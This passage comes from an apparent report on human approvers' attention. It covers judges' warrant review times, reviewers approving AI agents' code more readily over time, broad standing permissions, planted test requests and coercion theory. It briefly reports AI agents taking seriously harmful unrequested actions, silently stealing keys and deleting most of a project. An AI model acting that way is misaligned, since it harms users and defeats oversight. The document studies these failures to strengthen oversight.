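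The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and about one in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved more than 93% of applications the first time and 98% eventually. They spent a median of 2 minutes and 50 seconds on approvals and 6 minutes and 54 seconds on denials. In principle, denials should be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing element but must find all of them to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think the longer time for denials fits judges who expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may also be due to the recorded time including the time a judge spends giving a reason for a denial.

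The researchers also compared review times with reading speeds. The median approved application had 979 words, which would take an average adult just over four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal text faster than that, but many approvals came too quickly for a full reading even at 650 words a minute. Judges told the researchers that much of the text is boilerplate. The facts of the case alone had a median length of 465 words, which would take about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A typical approval left enough time to read the facts once and less than a minute to weigh them and prepare the warrant, while many left too little time even to read the facts.

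Accounting for other innocent explanations changed the result little. Judges approved applications for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which are short and urgent, in a median of 1:58, but excluding them raised the median for the remaining approvals only to 3:11. Counting only first submissions raised the overall median to 3:05. Removing near-duplicates lowered the median for approvals by about ten seconds.

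The finding closest to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal is that longer applications hardly took longer to approve. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would be damning if it meant that judges ignored length, but the study's medians for warrants involving a single type of crime point the other way:

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Implied words per minute |
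|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Across these types, review time rises almost in proportion to length. An ordinary correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and one approved application stayed open for 43 hours, so a few forgotten applications could hide much of the relationship. De Figueiredo and colleagues also found a statistically significant association between length and review time after controlling for other factors. Organisations computing this signal should compare median review times for short and long requests, or correlate ranks, before concluding that complexity makes no difference.

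Extreme values also explain part of a public dispute about the study. *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (KSL NewsRadio, 2026) reports the Utah Judiciary's claim that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. An average of 12 minutes and a median of 3 can describe the same records. In the study, the average was 22 minutes 45 seconds, and it fell to 9 minutes 3 seconds when the researchers removed 17 applications that had stayed open for more than 60 hours. The judiciary also says that it found inaccuracies in the study's data and that the researchers did not make the corrections it suggested. Its statement to KSL doesn't specify the inaccuracies, so it is hard to judge how much they matter.

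These times are evidence of hurried review, but not of fatigue, which is a decline over time. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds. That was long before electronic applications, so judges may never have taken much longer. No one knows how many of the Utah applications deserved approval, and de Figueiredo and colleagues could not obtain the text of the denied ones.

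### When the clock includes the queue

Most approval logs record when a request arrived and when the approver decided on it, but not when the approver opened it. The study of code reviewers shows that the time between arrival and decision can be badly misleading.

Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

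| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because more than half of the reviews contained only comments. Among reviews with a verdict, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%. Comments per review fell by 22%.

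The shift of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two ends of the series. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change, so a manager could not assume that any particular reviewer followed the group trend.

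Over the same two halves, the median time to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. If elapsed time measured attention, these reviewers would have become much more careful while they approved more and commented less. But the clock started when the agent submitted the code, so it included all the time the code sat in a queue:

elapsed time = waiting time + active review time

Suppose a reviewer spent 20 minutes on an early pull request and 10 minutes on a later one. With the medians above, waiting time would have risen from 3 hours 34 minutes to 13 hours 20 minutes. Elapsed time would have more than tripled even though active review time halved. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or given agents' routine work a lower priority, or that agents had started submitting at different times of day. A growing queue is useful information about workload, but it doesn't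 measure how closely anyone reads.

Recording when an approver opens a request, as Utah does, makes it possible to exclude the time the request spent in the queue. The time from opening to decision is still only an upper limit on attention, because an approver can open a request and then answer the telephone. Short times are therefore more informative than long ones. An approver can't read 1,000 words in ten seconds, but a request left open for an hour may not have been read at all.

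### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation for rising approval of AI-written code, mainly because reviewers also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust an agent would approve more but inspect as closely as before. Comments declined most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.556). Better code could also explain the rise in approvals, since all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025 and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

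A negative correlation between approval rates and comment counts does not by itself show that reviewers are making less effort, because the number of comments also depends on how many faults they find. A reviewer who receives cleaner code will approve more of it and comment less, even if they read every line as carefully as before.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code people wrote for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often, and approval of people's code had fallen to 29.1%. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become complacent about agents' code, or the agents may have improved.

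Several further checks narrow the possibilities without settling the matter:

- The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so the later changes were not simply smaller. They may still have been better.
- Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike. This points towards something in the reviewers, unless all three agents improved by similar amounts. The comparison rests on only 75 pairings of a reviewer with an agent.
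- Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. However, each person's tenth review necessarily comes later than their first, and with a median of 17 reviews per person the two effects are very hard to separate.

The study shows a change in behaviour, but not a fall in the catch rate. Counting later bugs in the approved code would not settle whether the catch rate fell, because agents could have improved while reviewers grew careless, leaving the number of bugs the same. Short of planting requests, the best test would be to have other people re-review a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates or the original verdicts. That would estimate how good the submitted code was in each period and how much the first reviewers missed.

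Yu and colleagues argue that the practical outcome is the same whatever the cause, because reviewers now approve more with less scrutiny. This is true of the approval itself, since an approver who stops reading will miss the rare harmful request even if they had excellent reasons to stop. But the cause affects what an organisation should do next. If the reviewers' trust is justified, the organisation could openly drop the review for low-risk changes and save time, but if it isn't, dropping the review would remove what little scrutiny remains.

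Outcome data can at least show that bad approvals happen. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. That rate applies only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. Records of harm also tend to omit harm that nobody notices. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that users usually noticed the damage immediately, but in 10% of the cases where the researchers could tell, users noticed only later, and in 8% they never noticed. The unnoticed cases typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys.

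### Permissions that end the questions

People who are tired of approving actions can also write a standing permission, a rule that approves a whole class of actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which Anthropic treats as practically the same because such a program can run almost any code. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

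A prompt's wording can lead a user to approve a broader rule than they realise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a case in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt offered an option not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who picks that option is judging one small edit, but the rule would also cover edits to other files.

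Standing permissions are not necessarily a sign of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept credentials and sensitive code off limits. These can be considered decisions that save attention for riskier requests. About 22% of practitioners refused blanket permission altogether. The scope of a rule and where it applies are therefore more informative than the number of rules. Allowing one test command inside a sandbox is reasonable, but allowing all Python code on a machine that holds customer data looks more like giving up, especially if the user wrote the rule after dozens of prompts in an hour.

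New rules also distort the other signals. Suppose an approver gets 100 requests a day. They approve all 95 routine ones and refuse 2 of the 5 unusual ones, so their approval rate is 98%. They then write a rule that covers the routine requests. Only the 5 unusual ones still produce a prompt, and the approval rate drops to 60%. The approver would look stricter in the log, although they judge requests the same way as before. An analyst can avoid this error by tracking the same types of request throughout and including actions approved under a rule in the count.

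Reports of file damage suggest that a log of individual decisions can miss many failures of user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the agent had permission to act without asking, so there was no decision about the harmful action to record. The other 25 involved uninformative prompts.

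One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. It may therefore also be worth monitoring how old a permission is, since it can outlast the task that justified it. Public reports can't be used to estimate how much standing permissions raise the risk, because users who grant them without harm have nothing to report.

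### An alarm for gradual decline

When a signal slips by a few points a week, each week looks much like the one before. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the shortfalls so that a slow decline becomes visible. Take the percentage of requests that an approver opens for more detail. Each week the running total S becomes

S = max(0, previous S + baseline − observed − k)

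The baseline is the approver's usual percentage and k is an allowance for small dips. The maximum keeps S from going below zero, so that a few very good weeks can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. With a baseline of 40%, k = 3 and an alarm threshold of 20, a steady decline looks like this:

| Week | Opened for detail | Baseline − observed − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −3 | 0 |
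| 2 | 36% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 31% | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 27% | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 24% | 13 | 30 |

The alarm sounds in week five, even though the percentage never fell by more than 5 points from one week to the next. A drop of that size could easily happen by chance when an approver handles 100 requests a week.

The weekly figure is noisier when an approver handles fewer requests, so false alarms are more common. By a standard approximation, an approver who hasn't changed would set off this alarm about once in 15 years at 100 requests a week, once in 18 months at 50, and once in four months at 20. Fifty requests a week may be too few for a large team, because 50 approvers each handling that many would together produce a false alarm about every ten days. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but real declines would take longer to detect.

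The alarm can also sound for reasons other than chance or fatigue. Suppose an approver opens the details of 60% of risky requests and 20% of routine ones. An even mix of the two gives the baseline of 40%. If nine in ten requests are routine, the rate drops to 24%, the same as in week five, even though the approver treats each kind of request as before. Separate baselines for risky and routine requests would prevent this mistake. A redesigned screen that shows the details without a click would cause a similar false alarm.

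A permanent drop of 3 points or less will never trigger the alarm, because it falls within the allowance. If an organisation resets the baseline every month to match recent behaviour, a slow decline may never raise S to the threshold. The method also compares approvers only with their own past, so someone who has never opened a request can't trigger the alarm. If an approver who has always opened 5% of requests stops entirely, S rises by only 2 points a week and the alarm takes 11 weeks to sound.

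### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer could collect review times to protect approvers from overload and later use them in performance evaluations. That would be unfair because the data is noisy, and an approver can look worse after a change in the mix of requests or a run of bad luck.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it, applies to approval logs because their signals are easy to fake. An approver can leave a request open while doing something else, click on the details without reading them, or add a comment that the change looks fine. They can also refuse a harmless request now and then to break up a long run of approvals, which makes the log look healthier but wastes other people's time. Even honest approvers have a reason to click more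 if they know that too few clicks will lead to an awkward conversation.

Keeping the measures secret would make them harder to game, but it would also make the surveillance worse. Signals that take some work to fake may be better, such as whether comments point to a specific fault, or whether the approver asks for more information about risky requests than about routine ones. An organisation can also reduce the incentive to cheat by giving approvers a break or a lighter queue after an alarm, instead of reprimanding them.

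Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on defects in the code they approved. Reviewers have little reason to game numbers that only they can see, and less to fear from them. This could help reviewers who have gradually become less careful without noticing. It would help less if a reviewer has a deadline in three hours and already knows they aren't reading the code.

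## Testing approvers with planted requests

A planted request is a harmful-looking but inert request that the organisation puts in the approver's ordinary queue. Its writer knows it should be refused, so refusing it counts as a catch and approving it as a miss. The share of planted requests that the approver refuses estimates the catch rate, which can't be estimated from an approval log.

The log can then provide an estimate of the false alarm rate. Nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, so the share of them that the approver refuses is close to that rate. Suppose an approver refuses 10 of 16 planted requests and 3% of ordinary ones. The formulas given earlier put sensitivity at about 2.2 and the criterion at about 0.8. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* takes the same approach to airport screening, sorting screeners' decisions on harmless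 and dangerous bags into the four outcomes of signal detection theory.

### Running a test

1. **Write the request.** It should be clearly harmful, and the screen should show enough for the approver to see that. An example is a payment to a regular supplier whose account number changed yesterday, with nothing on file to explain the change. Two colleagues who didn't write it should judge it separately and without a deadline. If they can't agree that it is harmful, a miss would prove nothing.
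2. **Place it at random.** Chance should decide the day, the hour and which request the approver gets.
3. **Record the decision,** along with how long the request stayed open and how many others the approver had already handled that day.
4. **Tell the approver** that it was a test, whether they refused it or not.
5. **Act on the result.** Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining.

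Approving a planted request must not execute anything. Anthropic's tester study ensured this by changing only the text on the screen, which is enough in a test environment. In live work, though, an approver who said yes to the swapped text might also release the original command, which they never saw. A separate request with no action behind it is safer, because a fault in the testing software can't then release a real command. The account numbers and file names in the request should also not match any real account or file, because a helpful approver may retype a command by hand. Someone on the security team should know about each test, or a correct refusal could start an investigation.

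### Projected threats at airports

Airports routinely test screeners this way. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. Many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

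Measuring performance is only one purpose of the system. Another is to make threats less rare, to offset the effect seen in the rare-target experiments. Planted requests would have the same side effect. The formula for an approver who wants to make as few mistakes as possible gives an idea of its size. Suppose one ordinary request in 1,000 is harmful and sensitivity is 2.3:

| Tests added per 1,000 requests | Share that look harmful | Best criterion | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
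|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3% | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.5 | 8% | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.0 | 21% | About 1 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.3 | 44% | About 7 |

Real approvers won't follow the formula exactly, but the direction is probably right. Frequent tests would raise the catch rate by lowering the criterion, without improving sensitivity. The gain would also apply to harmful requests from outside, but it would probably fade when the tests stopped. A catch rate measured with frequent tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a department that has none.

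All of this assumes that approvers can't tell a test from a real request, but screeners sometimes can. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and on average they judged 34% unrealistic. Some of these images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag or suitcase.

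The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the rest. Comparisons between screeners are more reliable, since those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test.

When approvers can recognise planted requests, the test overstates their catch rate, and it does so by more when the true rate is low. A request might be recognisable because it names a supplier with no payment history, or contains a command unrelated to the agent's task. Suppose approvers recognise a third of planted requests and refuse all of those. Someone who really catches 60% would score about 73%, and someone who really catches 30% would score about 53%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 20.

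### Whether feedback improves later behaviour

Simulated phishing is the most common test of this kind in offices. An employer sends its staff imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the test and gives advice. Several large field studies have tested whether people who get this feedback do better next time.

The most informative study is a randomised trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They tested 19,789 employees of a large American health organisation over eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, while a fifth saw only an error message that didn't mention phishing. On average, the trained groups' failure rate on later tests was 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1.8%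 for a fake password notice to 30.8% for a fake change to the vacation policy.

The effect is small partly because people hardly read the page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who were given one but didn't finish it, though those who finish may be more careful to begin with. Only people who fail see the advice, and a typical test caught about 10% of staff, so each test leaves most of them out. Telling approvers about the tests they pass would avoid this problem.

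Two phishing studies from ETH Zurich suggest that reminding people of the risk matters more than teaching them about phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not help, and could even make them more susceptible. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three test emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees. Training helped this time, but a plain warning about the consequences of failing, which taught nothing about phishing, worked at least as well. Explaining the mistake a day later worked about as well as explaining it immediately, so approvers could probably get the results of planted requests at the end of the day, without being interrupted.

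Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. They tested training given before a single simulated email, so the study doesn't test feedback given after a failure. The evidence is also less negative than the title suggests, because only 462 people went without training. They clicked 9.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for everyone else. The results are consistent with anything from a benefit of about 2 percentage points to a harm of about 3.5, a range that includes the small benefit Ho and colleagues found.

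Failing a test might make the next failure more likely. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 tests on 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for those, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the feedback page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may become bolder when a click has no bad consequences.

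The range in that result is wide because the low and high figures come from different statistical methods. Everyone who clicked also saw the feedback page, so the study can't separate the effect of the click from that of the feedback. Ho and colleagues could separate them because one group saw only an error message, and they found that feedback helped slightly. For test designers, the more useful finding may be that the effect was larger when the next email was more similar. The estimated effect was about 4 points when that email used none of the same persuasive tactics, and about 11 when it used exactly the same ones. The effect nearly vanished when the feedback page combined an emotional or rule-of-thumb message with a request to report suspicious emails, but with only 17 tests, other differences between the pages could explain this.

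Click rates from test emails don't carry over to approvals, because people can ignore an email. Hydari and colleagues could track opens for some of their test emails, and recipients opened only 35% of those. Rozema and Davis's figures imply that at least 80% of recipients neither clicked nor reported the message. Many people who passed may therefore never have looked at the email. An approver has to answer each request before the work can continue, so an inattentive approver is more likely to fail the test.

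### How many tests it takes

Suppose an approver normally catches 60% of harmful requests, and the organisation wants to know if this has dropped to 30%. It accepts a 5% chance of raising the alarm about an approver who hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing one who has. By the normal approximation, the number of planted requests it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

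where p₀ is the usual catch rate and p₁ the reduced one. The two constants are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to a one-sided 5% error and 80% power. With 0.6 and 0.3, the formula gives 15.8, so 16 planted requests.

In practice the organisation would flag anyone who catches six or fewer of the 16. An exact calculation shows that this rule flags about 6% of approvers who still catch 60%, and about 82% of those who have fallen to 30%. Smaller declines take far more tests:

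| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Planted requests needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | Nearly 4 months |
| 45% | 67 | About 15 months |
| 50% | 151 | Nearly 3 years |

At one planted request a week, even the 16 tests in the first row take about four months. The approver may tire and recover several times in that period, and the result would average over all of it. The calculation also assumes that the organisation already knows the usual rate is 60%. If it has to measure that rate too, it needs about 33 tests before the suspected decline and 33 after, which takes more than a year. If approvers recognise a third of the tests, as in the earlier example, the first row requires about 34 tests instead of 16.

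Raising the rate to five tests a week would give an answer in just over three weeks. But for someone who handles 100 requests a week, that is 50 tests per 1,000 requests, enough to change the behaviour the organisation is trying to measure.

The alternative is to pool results. A team of 20 approvers who each see one planted request a week produces 20 results a week, enough to notice within days if the whole team has dropped from 60% to 30%. Pooling is useful for measuring the effects of things the team shares, such as a redesigned screen or a busy season, but it is poor at finding individuals who are struggling. If four of the 20 fall to 10% and the others stay at 60%, the team's average drops only to 50%. Noticing that takes about eight weeks, and the average doesn't show which four fell.

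Pooled results also have to be reasonably independent. If all 20 approvers get the same request, an unusually hard one makes the whole team look careless, and a single approver who spots the test can warn the others. The phishing programme in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) dealt with this by randomly dividing staff into 30 groups, varying when the emails went out and never sending anyone the same template twice.

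Testers also need to control difficulty over time. Rozema and Davis had security staff grade each email on a scale from NIST, the American standards institute, and click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. They point out that a company with a target, such as a 2% click rate, may reach it by sending easy tests. A manager responsible for the team's catch rate would also be tempted to use easy tests. Drawing each test at random from a fixed pool of graded requests would make that harder to do.

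Few organisations will have enough people to tell whether their own feedback works. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and the benefit they found was a third as large as that difference.

### What tests do to trust

Employees may resent being deceived by a planted request. Lain, Jost and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt judged or ashamed after failing a phishing test, and warn that some might fail deliberately in protest. At some companies, people who fail lose internet access until they complete training, or risk their jobs. But Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the tests as practice, although people who volunteer for interviews may view the tests more favorably than most.

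The two American trials show how an employer can limit the harm from testing. At Ho and colleagues' organisation, staff knew that tests took place but not when, and had been assured that their results would not affect their employment. Rozema and Davis's company tells new employees about the tests when they join, and the researchers left out distressing stories such as a family emergency. Airports can't offer the same assurance about employment, since a screener who does badly has to stop screening. For most approvers, the assurance should take away little of a test's benefit, if that benefit comes mainly from being reminded.

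Punishing a single miss would be unfair and unpopular. An approver who catches 60% of harmful requests still misses 40% of them, and misses two in a row 16% of the time. In Ho and colleagues' trial, punishing every failure would have meant punishing the 56% of employees who failed at least once in eight months.

A planted request usually needs a requester. A planted payment request in a colleague's name makes that colleague look careless or dishonest until the approver learns it was a test. The organisation can ask the colleague's permission first or invent a requester, but an invented name makes the test easier to recognise.

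### Why the approver missed it

A missed test shows that review failed on that occasion. It doesn't show why, and the record of a miss looks the same whether the approver was tired, lacked the skill to recognise the harm, faced an unreadable prompt or felt unable to refuse. Follow-up tests can help to separate these:

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The approver catches similar requests early in the day or after a break |
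| Lack of skill | The approver misses them even when rested, with full information and no deadline |
| Unreadable prompt | Most colleagues miss the same request, but catch it once the screen shows the decisive fact |
| Pressure to approve | The approver can explain what was wrong, and approves more often when a superior is asking |

If planted requests are timed at random, the ones an approver sees late in the day are no harder on average than the early ones, so the approver's early and late results can be compared. Comparisons like this need many tests, so the quickest way to check one person is usually to go through a missed request with them, provided they can answer without fear.

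Retraining, the standard response to poor results, only addresses lack of skill. Lain, Jost and colleagues found that susceptibility to phishing had more to do with attention than knowledge, even among the people who failed most often, and that mandatory training brought those people no significant improvement. Repeated misses don't prove a personal failing, since someone else in the same job might miss just as many. The lasting differences that Hydari and colleagues describe include high-pressure jobs as well as weak technical knowledge.

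Passing the tests doesn't rule out coercion. An approver under threat may refuse every planted request, because nobody is forcing them to approve those, and still release the one payment that the threat is about.

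## What makes a sign-off coerced

An approver who says "I had no choice" may mean that someone threatened their children, or only that a director was in a hurry. The definition of a coerced sign-off requires a threat and the lack of an acceptable alternative, which excludes the second case. But it doesn't specify what counts as a threat, or how bad the alternatives must be. Philosophers and courts have disagreed about both, which affects what an investigator has to find out.

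### Threats and baselines

Modern work on coercion mostly starts from "Coercion", an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis, in which one person coerces another out of doing something if and only if six conditions hold. Forcing an approval means stopping the approver from refusing, so for approvals the conditions become:

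1. Someone aims to stop the approver from refusing.
2. That person communicates a claim to the approver.
3. According to the claim, they will respond to a refusal with something that makes refusing less attractive than approving.
4. The approver finds the claim credible.
5. The approver doesn't refuse.
6. Part of the approver's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

A bluff can satisfy all six conditions, so an investigator doesn't have to prove that the threat was real, only that the approver believed it. The sixth condition rules out an approver who had already decided to approve when the threat arrived. Under the fifth, a threat the approver resists is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers seem to agree with Nozick on the fifth condition, but a security team should record failed threats too, since the next approver may give in.

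Nozick's analysis covers pressure on a person's will and leaves out direct force. If an attacker presses the approver's finger onto a fingerprint reader, the approver hasn't chosen anything. Older writers counted both force and threats of force as coercion. The distinction matters little for the approval record, because either way it contains an approval that wasn't the approver's own decision.

The third condition is hard to apply because an ordinary offer has the same form. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing. The usual answer is that a threat, unlike an offer, makes people who refuse worse off than some baseline. A robber's victim would normally keep both wallet and health, but the travel agent's customer wouldn't normally get a free holiday.

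Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean what someone predicts or what they are entitled to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beaten at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

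The philosopher Michael Gorr thought preferences should then decide every case, even when the two baselines agree. But people can prefer almost anything. If employees preferred to be paid for doing nothing, Gorr's view would imply that an employer who threatens to dismiss idle staff is coercing them.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. It counts a proposal as a threat if the proposer would respond to a refusal by leaving the other person worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. For coercion, Wertheimer also requires that the person have no reasonable choice but to give in. Nozick has no such requirement, so the two accounts disagree about petty threats. If a director threatens to spread a silly rumour about a finance officer, and this leads her to approve a payment, Nozick's conditions are met, but Wertheimer would probably say that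 she could reasonably have refused.

They can also disagree when someone has been getting away with misconduct. Suppose the director has always ignored the officer's inflated expense claims, and now says he will report them unless she releases the payment. She expected him to keep ignoring them and would prefer that baseline, so by Nozick's rule he is threatening her. Wertheimer's baseline gives a less obvious answer because she has no right to have false claims ignored, though most people would still call this blackmail.

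Elhauge's distinction in contract law between contrived threats and uncontrived warnings may help here. The director is warning the officer if he would have reported the claims whatever happened to the payment, but he has contrived a threat to get her approval if he would report them only because she refused. An investigator could check, for example, whether he had begun a report before he needed the payment released.

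### Duress and undue influence

Wertheimer developed his account partly by surveying American court decisions, so it resembles the law of duress. In American law, a contract is voidable if an improper threat led a person to agree to it and they had no reasonable alternative. The victim may then cancel the contract or keep it.

*Real Assent*, a textbook chapter on contract law, gives the example of a mechanic, Olson, who threatens to break his agreement with a customer, Jack, over a replacement transmission. If Jack can easily find and afford another transmission, he may have the reasonable alternative of suing Olson for the cost in small claims court. If Jack is poor and needs the car immediately, the threat is improper and he can cancel the new contract he agreed to under the threat. Such a threat can be acceptable, for instance if the part unexpectedly costs Olson three times what he had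 planned.

The same threat can therefore amount to duress against one person and not another. A director may make the same threat to two finance officers, and perhaps only the one without savings or other job prospects has no reasonable alternative to signing. An investigator can't determine whether the threat was duress from the director's email alone, because the email doesn't describe the officer's situation.

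Undue influence is a separate legal idea that doesn't require a threat. It applies when someone exploits a position of trust or power to get an agreement that the other person would not have given freely. A typical example is a carer who persuades a dependent patient to change a will. In an approval workflow, a senior partner might say "trust me on this one" whenever a junior who has relied on them for years hesitates. The junior's approval isn't fully free, but it isn't a coerced sign-off as defined here. The line between undue influence and ordinary persuasion is blurred, and it depends more on the relationship than on the words.

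Legal remedies are less useful for approvals than for contracts. A court can release someone from an agreement, but it can't restore a deleted database, and a fraudster may have moved the money long before the case reaches court.

### One payment, five versions

A finance officer has to decide whether to approve a payment of €180,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. Left to herself, she would not approve it until someone had phoned the supplier to confirm the change. In each of the following versions, she releases the payment and the log shows "approved".

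| Version | What happens | Coerced or deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A colleague argues honestly that the supplier will stop deliveries on Monday | Neither |
| Lawful order | A court orders the company to pay into the new account, and she faces a fine if she refuses | Not deceived; philosophers dispute whether it is coercion |
| Threat of dismissal | A director says she will lose her job unless she releases the payment | Not deceived; disputed, and dependent on the details |
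| Threat of violence | A caller says he will hurt her family unless she releases the payment | Coerced |
| Lie about who is asking | A caller imitates the chief executive and says he has checked the details himself | Deceived |

The colleague in the first version predicts something unpleasant without threatening it, because the supplier decides whether to deliver. If the colleague controlled the deliveries and was holding them back to get the payment released, the same prediction would be a threat.

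Theories of coercion disagree about whether a court order coerces the officer. Aquinas and Kant treated the state's power to punish as a central case of coercion, so on their view the court coerces the officer, though it may be right to do so. On Wertheimer's view, the prospect of a fine isn't a threat, because someone who defies a valid order ought to be fined, and the prospect therefore leaves her no worse off than she should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats justified coercion as a difficulty for moral accounts like his. An investigator can avoid the dispute by recording that the court made the decision and that the officer's job was to check that the order was genuine.

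An instruction from her own manager is different. If the workflow requires her approval so that the manager can't release payments alone, a manager who can order her to approve has removed that safeguard, even without a threat.

For the threat of dismissal, it matters whether the company is entitled to dismiss her for refusing. If its rules tell her to reject payments to unverified accounts, it would be punishing her for doing her job. If a colleague has already verified the account and she is holding up the payment out of spite, warning her that she may lose her job is ordinary management. Custom can mislead because, in a company that has always dismissed people who refuse a director, she would have expected to lose her job for refusing anyway. The director hasn't made her position worse than it would normally be, but he has made it worse than it ought to be. Nozick would agree with Wertheimer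 in this case, because the officer prefers the moral baseline.

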